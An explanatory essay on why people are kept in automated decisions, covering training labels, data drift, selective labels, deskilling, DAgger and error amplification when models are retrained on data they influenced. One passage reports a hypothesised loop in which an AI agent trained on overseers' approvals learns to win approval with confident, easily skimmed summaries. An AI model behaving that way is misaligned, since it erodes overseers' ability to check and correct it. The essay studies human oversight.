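# Keeping people in automated decisions to supply training labels and preserve practical judgement

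## Why might people be needed in automated decisions?

Automated systems now make or prepare many decisions that people used to make alone, such as diagnosing a patient or granting a loan. For example, a hospital's software marks the parts of a mammogram that may show cancer, and a radiologist examines the image and confirms or rejects each mark. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such software a "medical image analyzer". FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) says that the software directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image and does not replace a qualified radiologist's review. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, still listed this class of device in July 2026.

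Suppose the software becomes so accurate that the radiologist almost always agrees with it, and the hospital considers dropping her review. This would save her time, but developers might no longer have a record of her decisions to help them improve the software. Over time, she might also lose her ability to read a mammogram without help.

Each time the radiologist confirms or rejects a mark, she produces a label, which is the answer attached to a case. Developers use labels to train or test models. Her label is a judgement label, which records what a person thought correct. If the patient is found two years later to have had a cancer at that spot, that fact is an outcome label, which records what later happened. Labels for cases that arose after the hospital installed the software are fresh labels. Developers want them because of data drift, the change over time in the cases a system receives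 or in the right answers to them. For example, if the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to screen younger women, the model receives images unlike those it was trained on. The usual remedy is retraining, which means fitting the model again on data that include the newer cases.

A human in the loop makes, approves or corrects individual decisions before they take effect. The radiologist is in the loop as long as the result waits for her decision. If the software issued results by itself while she watched and could step in, she would be "on the loop", which usually means that a human could intervene but need not (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). She could also be absent altogether. Common usage is looser. Wilson and colleagues object that talk of loops blurs the difference between a learning process, in which people's feedback improves a model, and a decision process,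 in which people are supposed to catch its mistakes. A radiologist can also be in the loop only on paper. If she accepts marks merely because the software made them, the decision is in effect automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

She might lose both visual skill and practical judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and decide well where no rule settles it. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill after automation reduces its use. A trainee who starts work after the software arrives risks never-skilling, which means failing to acquire the skill at all because the software does the work through which her seniors learned it.

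People may also be needed in a decision because someone has to answer for it, and the EDPS treats oversight mainly as a way to protect the rights of the person the decision is about. These reasons would apply even if the model needed no more labels and the radiologist never lost any skill, so evidence about labels and skill cannot determine whether they justify keeping people involved.

### The label argument

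The case for keeping people as a source of labels runs as follows.

1. A deployed model stays accurate only if its developers keep obtaining fresh labels, because cases drift.
2. Fresh labels come from the decisions that people make on live cases.
3. Full automation ends those decisions.
4. Therefore full automation cuts the model off from what keeps it accurate.

The need for fresh labels has reasonable but qualified support. *MLHOps* (2023), on running machine-learning systems in healthcare, reports that retraining improved models in some clinical uses, including the diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but that updates can also make a model worse or introduce bias. When the FDA was drawing up its rule for image analyzers, one commenter asked it to require data from clinical use where necessary, to compare with the results that makers had submitted before sale. The FDA declined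 because it had regulated these devices for nearly 20 years and had seen no signal that such studies were needed. The absence of a signal is weak evidence that accuracy was stable, since a slow decline is hard to notice without collecting data that would reveal it.

Automating decisions largely ends the supply of human decisions that could show when a model is wrong. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that gives a model more authority in stages. At first, the model answers each case, but a person makes the actual decision without seeing its answer. These decisions are independent labels, which are judgement labels that a person gives without having seen the model's answer. The system compares them with the model's answers to keep a running score. In a later stage, the model decides by itself unless it abstains, so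 the system gets human labels only when the model defers to a person or someone chooses to review a case. The model's other decisions don't change its score because there is no human decision to compare them with. A low score would return the model to the first stage, but a model that is wrong without abstaining could keep its authority as long as nobody reviews its decisions.

In some tasks, apparently only a person can supply the labels. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tested an inspection system that keeps a bank of images of normal products. When the system wrongly flags a good item, a reviewer corrects the error and the image is added to the bank. The test used pictures of toothbrushes and measured how well the system then separated good items from defective ones in images it had not seen. The measure was AUROC, where 0.5 is chance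 and 1 is perfect.

| How the bank grew | Labels needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer corrected the system's errors | 12.6 on average | 0.972 |
| Reviewer labelled randomly chosen images | the same number | 0.901 |
| Reviewer checked every image and added all the normal ones | about 29 | 0.974 |

A single defective item mislabelled as normal would have corrupted the bank, so nobody could safely add images without checking them, and the reviewer was "the only source" of new data after deployment. The evidence is limited to one product, but the comparison with random labelling supports the idea that each label can be more useful when a person reviews the model's errors than when they label whatever comes up.

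The premise most open to doubt is that fresh labels must come from people deciding live cases. A lender learns whether a borrower repaid without asking anyone's opinion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that tasks differ in how easily their results can be verified, from mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, to open-ended research, which requires expensive, labour-intensive oversight or a great deal of trust. Even where only a person can judge whether a result is right, they can do so after it takes effect. A hospital could let the software report on images and pay radiologists to read a sample of them afterwards.

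Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee training labels either. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of how software teams sort reported problems, finds that existing systems often treat human input as a check after the fact and do not learn from it. In such cases, an engineer's correction fixes one case but does not improve the next version of the model.

### The judgement argument

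The second case concerns the people themselves.

1. People acquire practical judgement by deciding cases, and lose it when they stop.
2. Automation takes the cases away, and nothing else gives equivalent practice.
3. Sooner or later people must decide without the system or against it, because it fails or meets a case it cannot handle.
4. Therefore people will be unfit to decide when someone needs them to.

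The argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This kind of physical skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. The operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

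Bainbridge made a similar point about knowledge. People most easily recall what they use often, and an operator's understanding of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Decades before the term "never-skilling" existed, she reported a concern that automated plants monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", and that no one could expect later generations of operators to have those skills.

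Operators could not reliably monitor the computer. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant had also installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, who now had to judge whether those decisions were acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

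She bases her argument on earlier studies of skill and attention, not a new experiment, and much of her paper concerns manual control under time pressure, which is quite different from reading a mammogram. Later evidence from medicine is consistent with her argument, though it comes from an observational study. After their centres introduced AI, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it.

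The claim that nothing else gives equivalent practice looks weakest, and Bainbridge did not make it. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly argue that an organisation can preserve the ability to check work without preserving every task through which people learned it. They cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. They add that whether exercises reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work should be assessed task by task.

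Bainbridge also saw a limit to simulation, since no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. This probably matters more for practical judgement than for a skill such as landing an aircraft, because whoever writes an exercise usually has to decide the right answer beforehand, and practical judgement is for cases in which no rule supplies one. But people learn no better from live work if nobody finds out how the case ended. For example, a radiologist who rejects a mark and never hears of the patient again has exercised judgement but received no feedback on it.

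In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. They argue that overseeing an agent makes a person worse at overseeing it. The user, who is usually also the supervisor, approves one proposed action after another, faces more intermediate output than she can read, and gradually stops paying close attention to what she approves.

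Gan and Gan distinguish between an expert who has not followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. The distinction matters because a briefing may help someone who has lost track and a rest may help someone who is tired, but neither restores a lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw on evidence of all these problems, including developers' own accounts of their flagging attention, which reveal little about what those developers could still do unaided after a week off.

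They also answer the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect that supervising an agent is harder work, but it does not establish that the supervisor's skill declines over the years, which the judgement argument depends on.

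### How the two arguments connect

The arguments for involving people overlap when one person's decisions serve as both a safeguard and training data. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model. A user of an AI agent can have all three roles.

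Mitchell and colleagues describe how a decline in oversight could reinforce itself. A tired or disengaged overseer approves a plan that an alert one would have questioned. The developers count the approval as a success and train on it. The next version of the agent is slightly better at winning approval, for instance through confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. They present the loop as a possibility and have not measured the whole loop.

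A simpler version of this problem could occur at the hospital. If a radiologist who is out of practice confirms a false mark, the label records a cancer that is not there, and the retrained model marks more images like it. This is a form of what researchers call error amplification. It happens only to the extent that the labels depend on her judgement. If the developers also trained the model on patient outcomes, it would be penalised for marking cancers that never appeared, even if she had confirmed the marks.

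Work that meets one of these needs may also not meet the other. A radiologist who spends an afternoon each week on simulated cases keeps in practice but adds no new labels. A colleague who confirms the software's marks all day produces thousands of labels, but may hardly ever search an image from scratch.

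## Where do fresh labels come from, and which ones need a human decision?

A deployed model needs fresh labels partly because of data drift. A new scanner or younger patients can cause drift, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives other examples: new records software that changes the format of the data, wealthier residents who bring a different pattern of illness, and a celebrity's rare diagnosis that prompts many more people to see their doctors.

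Sometimes the old labels don't cover a new kind of case. A lender that has only served salaried employees has no record of how self-employed borrowers repay, and retraining on its existing data won't provide one.

Developers also need fresh labels to measure how well the model performs now, even if they never retrain it. Fairly few labels can be enough. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, a random sample of 400 labelled cases will usually estimate its error rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to notice if the rate doubles. The sample has to be random, because cases that someone picked out for looking odd would reveal little about the rest.

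In one study of retraining, fresh labels helped mainly when they were combined with older ones. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, trained models to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar to young people with type 1 diabetes. They used about 11,300 weekly observations from 496 people in four datasets, and divided each dataset into six batches by date. Models retrained on all past data, or on a random sample of it, were the most accurate and the most stable. Models retrained on the latest batch alone fluctuated more and treated groups of patients less equally. A model that was never retrained usually did worse than the best two, but it was not always the worst of the four.

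These labels came from glucose sensor readings, so nobody had to judge a case. A week counted as high risk if the sensor recorded more than three episodes above 250 mg/dL that each lasted at least three hours. Few organisations have a sensor that can supply their labels, and most depend on a mix of the following sources.

| Source of labels | Main cost | Delay | Must a person make the live decision? |
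|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Little to record, but revealing some outcomes means taking risks | Days to years | No |
| Recorded human decisions | Little beyond the cost of the decision itself | None | Yes |
| Human corrections | A reviewer's time | Short, if someone reviews promptly | No, since a reviewer can also correct afterwards |
| Labels bought separately | Expert time, often several experts per case | Depends on when experts are free | No |

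### Later outcomes

An outcome label takes little extra work to collect when the organisation already records the outcome, as a lender does when a borrower misses a payment. But outcomes often take a long time to observe. In one child-welfare dataset, researchers counted a child as placed in care if the placement happened within 730 days of a call to a hotline. A model trained on such labels can only learn from calls that are at least two years old, which is a problem if the cases have changed since.

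The outcome may also be a poor stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites a health programme that used patients' predicted costs to measure their needs. Black patients in the United States often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so an algorithm trained on costs could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. Acting on a case can also change its outcome. If a social worker's visit makes a child safer, the record shows no harm, although the decision to visit was right.

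The most serious difficulty is that many outcomes can be observed only after a particular decision. Researchers call these labels selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender approves 600 and refuses 400. The lender will learn whether each of the 600 repays, but never whether the other 400 would have repaid, because they received no loan.

A model trained on the 600 therefore estimates the wrong probability. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) distinguish two probabilities in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. The lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of default (Y = 1) given what it knows about an applicant (X). Its data only let it estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of default among similar applicants whom someone chose to approve (D = 1). The two can differ greatly if loan officers noticed something about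 the applicants that the data do not include.

Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, a condition called positivity. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, it has no such borrowers to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and her co-authors give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so a model could not learn from outcomes how they behave on release.

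The lender can fill the gap by approving some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approves 5% of the 400 at random, it gets 20 new labels each round. If 30% of these borrowers default, it should expect 6 defaults and 14 repaid loans. At a loss of, say, $5,000 per default, the round costs $30,000, less whatever the lender earns on the other 14 loans.

Each of the 20 labels represents 20 refused applicants, so even this small sample helps the lender estimate the default rate for the whole pool. Suppose 30 of the 600 approved borrowers also default, a rate of 5%. The 6 defaults in the random sample imply that about 120 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, which gives 150 defaults among all 1,000 applicants, or 15%. A lender that looked only at its approved borrowers would have estimated 5% for the whole pool. With only 20 labels, the estimate is rough, and the true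 default rate among refused applicants could plausibly lie anywhere from 10% to 50%. After ten rounds, the lender would have 200 labels and a range of about 24% to 36%, but about 60 of those 200 borrowers would have defaulted.

The lender doesn't need a loan officer to get the missing labels. It gets them by varying its decisions, and a computer can pick 20 names at random as well as a person can. The 400 labels are missing whether an officer or a model refused the applicants, so bringing back an officer who refuses the same people would not supply them.

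Randomising is not always acceptable, though. No court would release a random sample of murder suspects to see what they do. At a child-abuse hotline, randomising would send social workers to families nobody was worried about, which uses staff time and may distress the families. A lender could limit its losses by experimenting only with small loans or with applicants who narrowly missed approval, but it still wouldn't learn whether the applicants it left out would have repaid.

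### Recorded human decisions

Unlike outcomes, decisions leave a record for refused cases as well as approved ones. The record is available at once and takes almost no extra work, since someone had to make the decision anyway. Decisions are the only one of these sources that by definition requires people to decide live cases.

In 2018, De-Arteaga and her co-authors used such decisions to fill some of the gaps in selective labels. Their data came from the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report needs investigation. The county received 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014, with more than 800 variables for each referral. The outcome was placement outside the home, which the researchers could see only if a worker had sent the case for investigation.

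They first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, which were available for every call. If this model gave a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, they took that as a sign that workers consistently rejected such calls, and added the call to the training data as though they had observed that no placement followed. For the other calls, they used real outcomes where these existed.

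On the real data, the added labels made no difference to how well the model ranked cases by risk overall. The researchers think this is because there were few calls that workers predictably rejected, and so few labels to add. They then altered the data to create a large group of calls that workers consistently and correctly rejected. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on this group, and adding the labels corrected the problem. The failure did not show up when they tested the model only on calls with known outcomes.

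The improvement on the altered data shows that the method can work when experts are right, but the researchers had set up the test so that the experts were right. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception, and they left that problem for later work. The method also does not help when workers act on information that is not in the data.

What looks like agreement among experts may also be one person's habit, because usually only one worker assesses each call, and the same person may take most of the night calls. In their 2021 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore calculated how much a predicted decision would change if any one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. If no single worker could change it much, they treated the prediction as a sign of real agreement. They found calls that workers considered high risk although the placement outcome did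 not fully capture the danger, and their method made the model significantly more precise on these calls. They also say that recorded data alone cannot show whether workers who agree are right.

After automating the work, a company could keep using an archive of such decisions, at least for the kinds of case the archive covers, but it would have no past decisions to use for a new kind of case.

Disagreement between people can be just as useful, for a different reason. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) models a recruiter who prefers one type of candidate even though another type is more likely to pass the interview. If she were perfectly consistent, she would never interview the second type, and an algorithm trained on her record would copy her bias. But her mood, the weather or a sports result occasionally leads her to pick the second type. The company then interviews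 someone it would normally have rejected and finds out how good they are. Cowgill calls such decisions "inadvertent A/B tests", after experiments in which companies show randomly chosen users different versions of a product. Very consistent experts may therefore supply worse training data than erratic ones.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) reports an experiment at a company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm overrode experienced human screeners at random, and the interviews were double-blind. Applicants chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. The largest gains came from the types of applicants that screeners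 had rarely selected but had judged inconsistently.

This is good evidence that the algorithm chose better. The evidence that it did so because of the screeners' inconsistency is weaker, since Cowgill randomised the use of the algorithm and not the amount of inconsistency in the old decisions. He describes human inconsistency as an inefficient and poorly targeted source of variation compared with deliberate randomisation, useful mainly where an organisation cannot or will not randomise. It may also disappear once people have the algorithm's advice. When Cowgill told screeners the algorithm's assessment, they deferred to it. If they always did so, their decisions would add no variation, and the labels would partly record the model's own output.

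### Human corrections

A correction is a label that someone gives after seeing the model's answer. Corrections take a reviewer's time, but a small number can be enough. The toothbrush inspection system needed only about a dozen corrected images. The reviewer doesn't have to approve each decision beforehand. A bank employee who reverses a mistaken refusal a week later produces the same label as one who catches it before it goes out, though the applicant has waited a week for the money.

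When nobody corrects a case, the model may have been right, or the reviewer may not have looked. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that even a conscientious supervisor can draw the wrong conclusion if she checks only some cases. The supervisor oversees a machine that recommends, for example, whether patients need a biopsy. She weighs its recommendation against her own opinion and does what seems best for each patient. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy. The researchers call this verification bias.

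Suppose the machine is better than she is, but few patients need a biopsy. While she trusts it, she orders only the biopsies it recommends, so she sees its successes and false alarms but not the cases it missed. Because disease is rare, the false alarms outweigh the successes in her estimate, and her trust falls. She goes back to her own judgement, and can now compare the machine's advice with the result for every patient she chooses to biopsy, including those for whom it recommended no biopsy. The machine does well in this comparison, so her trust recovers and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she never learns whether the machine is better, however many patients she sees.

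If many patients need a biopsy, the doctor can also make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better than she is. Once she trusts the machine, she keeps seeing its frequent successes, which confirm her trust, but not its misses.

The proofs assume a supervisor who draws correct statistical conclusions from everything she sees, which real supervisors do not always do. This makes the result more troubling, because she fails for lack of information, not through carelessness or prejudice against machines. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out that people may keep overriding an algorithm simply because their work prevents them from learning how good it is.

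In one version of the model, the supervisor acts only on her own judgement and uses the machine's recommendations just for comparison, and she does learn the truth. This supports having people make some live decisions independently, at least for a trial period. But if the machine is better than its staff, the hospital would lose that benefit during the trial. It could instead follow up a random sample of the patients the machine cleared, for example with another scan a year later. This would reveal some of the machine's misses while letting staff keep using its help.

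### Labels bought separately from the decision

An organisation can also pay for independent labels on cases it has already decided. For example, the hospital could have three radiologists each read the same 400 randomly chosen mammograms after its software had reported on them. At two minutes per reading, this would take 40 hours in total, which the hospital could spread over a year.

For many tasks, labelling costs more. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that qualified labellers are scarce, the data are often sensitive, and panels with several highly skilled experts per case are expensive, so they tried to learn more from decisions that organisations had already recorded. A panel also works only from the file, so it will not know that a caller sounded frightened unless the call worker wrote it down. Nor can a panel find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. Its members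 can only give their opinion, whereas the 20 random approvals in the lending example show whether those applicants repay.

Collecting labels after a model has acted is especially useful when its actions determine what it faces next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this case in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. If a small mistake takes the program towards the edge, it has little to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

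Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance of a mistake at each step in situations like those the expert faced. The program has T chances to make a first mistake, and each could spoil up to T later steps, so its extra mistakes can reach the order of T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this upper bound is 100, or a mistake at every step. A program that made its first mistake with 1% probability at each step and never recovered would go wrong on about 37 of the 100 steps on average, compared with the one mistake expected from a 1% error rate.

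The remedy of Ross and colleagues is a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a program on the recordings.
2. The program performs the task itself and gets into situations of its own making.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action she would have taken.
4. The developers add the new labels to all the earlier ones, train a new program and repeat the process.

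With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to the order of uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If cost means the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so uTε for the same figures is at most 1 instead of 100. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than before. The ε in this second bound is the best program's error across all the situations collected, which may be harder than those the expert met, so it could exceed 0.01. The proof also places technical conditions on how the developers measure error during training.

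DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* A human supplied the labels for the racing game, while the "expert" for *Super Mario Bros.* was a planning program. Some versions let the expert take control part of the time in later rounds, but in the version that often worked best, the expert controlled the task only in the first round and after that only labelled what the program had done.

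DAgger helps less with tasks such as reading mammograms, where the software's answer for one patient doesn't change the next patient's image. Where it does apply, someone has to let the program make mistakes so that it reaches the situations it needs to learn from. This is harmless in a racing game, but on a public road a person would have to sit at the wheel, ready to take over. She would be there for safety, and someone else could label the recordings the next day.

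## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it has influenced?

In DAgger, a program's mistakes do not corrupt the labels, because the expert decides each label herself. But in a hospital or a bank, the model's answer often affects the label that the next version learns from. It can do so in two ways, which distort the records in opposite directions.

Suppose a model in an intensive-care unit predicts which patients will die within 48 hours. It flags a woman who would have recovered, her doctors move her to palliative care, and she dies. The hospital's records now show a correct prediction. The model then flags a man who will die without treatment. His doctors treat him at once and he lives, so the records show a false alarm.

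| | Accepted error | Prevented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Was the warning right? | No | Yes |
| What people did | Accepted it | Acted on it and prevented the harm |
| What the records show | A correct warning | A false alarm |
| How accurate the model looks | Better than it is | Worse than it is |
| Likely effect of retraining | More false alarms | More missed patients |

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) use "error amplification" only for accepted errors. They treat prevented outcomes as a different problem that needs different remedies.

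### When a wrong prediction becomes the label

Adam and colleagues use a simple rule to describe how an error enters the data. In this rule, 1 means that a patient dies and 0 means that she survives.

1. If the true label is 1, the recorded label is 1.
2. If the true label is 0 and the model does not flag the patient, the recorded label is 0.
3. If the true label is 0 and the model flags her, the recorded label is 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0.

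The number p is the chance that the error goes uncorrected. It is below 1 if clinicians sometimes reject a wrong prediction, or if they follow it and the patient survives anyway. Under the rule, only false alarms corrupt labels, but the same analysis works if misses corrupt them instead.

If a model wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 patients who would survive, all 100 false alarms become wrong labels at p = 1, and about 50 do at p = 0.5. If another 100 patients really were going to die, the records show 200 deaths at p = 1, half of which result from the model's errors.

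A hospital that checked the model against its records would also miss some or all of these errors. At p = 1, every false alarm is recorded as a correct warning, so the hospital would find none. At p = 0.5, it would find 50 false alarms among 950 recorded survivors, or about 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

The next version of the model learns that patients like the 100 it wrongly flagged tend to die, so it flags more of them. An earlier paper, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), found that if clinicians adopt every prediction, the false-alarm rate grows with each update.

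Outcome labels offer less protection in intensive care than they did for the mammograms, because acting on a prediction of death can cause the death, whereas confirming a false mark could not cause a cancer. Hospitals often test a model first in a silent trial, running it on current patients without showing clinicians its predictions. Such a trial cannot reveal error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions.

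Adam and colleagues therefore simulated the process in their 2022 paper. They used about 31,000 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, each with 48 features, to train and test models that predict death within 48 hours. They first trained the models on records from 1996 to 1998, then updated them every year with new labels corrupted according to the rule, and tested each version on the next year's patients. In most experiments they set p to 1, which represents full automation.

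The model gives each patient a probability of death and flags everyone above a threshold. Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who die with the share of deaths that the model flags. On these records, that threshold produced a false-alarm rate of 19%. The researchers compared it with a stricter threshold that produced 9%. The stricter threshold gave a worse F1 score at first, but after 2002 the models that used it ranked patients by risk better on average, and the largest of them eventually had a better F1 score too.

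No single false-alarm rate is safe for every task, because the damage depends on how common the outcome is. A false-alarm rate of 1% corrupts almost 1% of all labels if 99% of patients survive, but only 0.01% if 1% survive.

Model size made no clear difference when the initial false-alarm rate was 10%, but at 20% the deeper neural networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A large network can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. With uncorrupted labels, the largest network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data, so a developer who compared the two only on such labels could choose the one that would later do worse. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting every detail of its data substantially reduced the deterioration.

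Keeping old data also helped. How often the researchers updated the model hardly mattered when they kept all past records, including those from before deployment. When they discarded older records, frequent updates did more harm because corrupted labels then made up a larger share of the training data.

Adam and colleagues tested three software methods for finding and removing the wrong labels in a set of credit records, and none found these errors more reliably than chance. The most effective remedy on the intensive-care records was to leave out every new case that the model had flagged. This removes the wrong labels, but also all the deaths that the model predicted correctly.

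### What the simulation implies about human checking

One experiment in the 2022 paper bears on whether an imperfect human check is worth having. It compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. One model had a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the simulation corrected half of its errors at random (p = 0.5). The other had a stricter threshold and a rate of 10%, and the simulation corrected none of its errors (p = 1). Each initially produced about 100 wrong labels per 1,000 survivors, but the model with random corrections deteriorated considerably less.

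Adam and colleagues explain that the two methods remove different errors. A stricter threshold removes the model's least confident errors and leaves all of its most confident ones. Random correction removes half of both kinds. Suppose the model predicts with high confidence that 40 patients with the same unusual blood result will die, when all 40 would survive. Under the stricter threshold, the records could show all 40 as deaths. With random correction, about 20 of these patients keep the right label, so the next model has evidence that such patients can survive.

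This is encouraging for human checking because it suggests a reviewer who misses half of the model's errors could still do a lot to protect the next version. But the experiment used a random draw in place of a clinician, and the draw was equally likely to correct any error, which is probably the least realistic part of the simulation. If a real clinician questions the model only when its probability is barely above the threshold, she removes the same errors as a stricter threshold would, and most of the advantage disappears. If a misleading test result leads both her and the model to the same error, p is close to 1 for those patients however carefully she works.

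Because the rule always records a true death as a death, the simulated reviewer also never overruled a correct warning, though a real one sometimes would. The value of p stayed constant over the years, whereas a clinician may check less as she comes to trust the model. The 2020 paper did vary clinicians' trust over time, but again only in simulation.

### When a correct warning prevents the outcome

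Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would get worse without extra care. Staff respond and prevent 30 of these cases. In the records, only 30 of the 100 flagged patients got worse, so the model appears to have been right 30% of the time, although it was actually right 60% of the time. Careful staff make this error larger, because each case they prevent is recorded as a false alarm.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) studied "naive updating", in which developers repeatedly replace a risk score with one trained on data that the old score has influenced. They show that the scores may settle at a point where they predict their own effect, or eventually alternate between two values.

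As an example of the alternation, suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above 30%.

1. The first model gives these patients a score of 40%, so doctors treat them and 10% get worse.
2. The second model learns from that year's data and gives them 10%. Doctors do not treat them, and 40% get worse.
3. The third model gives them 40% again, and the cycle repeats.

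Each model describes the previous year's data accurately and is wrong about the patients it is used on.

If doctors instead adjust their effort gradually to the score, the scores can settle. Suppose a score of s reduces the risk from 40% to 40% × (1 − s). The first model predicts 40%, which leads to an observed risk of 24%. A model trained on that result predicts 24%, which leads to an observed risk of 30.4%, and later versions converge on about 28.6%. That prediction is accurate only because doctors act on it. A doctor who took 28.6% as the risk without treatment would underestimate it by more than 11 percentage points. Liley and colleagues argue that neither pattern is desirable, and show that actual performance may worsen even when the methods for fitting the model improve.

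Scotland's health service has faced this problem with its SPARRA score, which estimates a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital in the next 12 months. The third version came into use in 2012–13 and covers almost the whole population. General practitioners can see the scores and may give extra care to people at high risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was trained on data from 2013 to 2018, when the third was already in use. If doctors had given extra care to people with a particular risk factor, that factor might no longer appear dangerous in the new data, and the new score could lead doctors to give those people less care.

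The researchers proposed showing doctors whichever of the two scores was higher. On past data, this made the predictions slightly less accurate but avoided underestimating those patients' risk. They describe the hazard as a possibility and did not measure how much the old score had changed the new data.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this kind of retraining on 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, 2023). According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after a single retraining. HealthDay (2023) reports that the researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model catches, at 90%. A model that had correctly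 cleared 800 of 1,000 survivors would then clear only 488 to 728 and falsely flag the rest.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first introduced a model for acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, and the new model had 8% to 15% lower specificity as a result. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital therefore can't rule out contaminated labels just because a model is new.

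Even a hospital that never retrains its model has to measure how well the model works, and treatment that prevents the predicted outcomes distorts that measurement. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a model's true accuracy stayed constant while the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points. The model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% in relative terms, so a true sensitivity of 80% would look like 48%. A hospital might therefore replace a model that was working well.

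Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how many outcomes the model's alerts prevented. It recovered the model's true accuracy in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and nobody can fully verify the assumptions behind that estimate. The correction also works only for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts.

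### How large is the effect in a real hospital?

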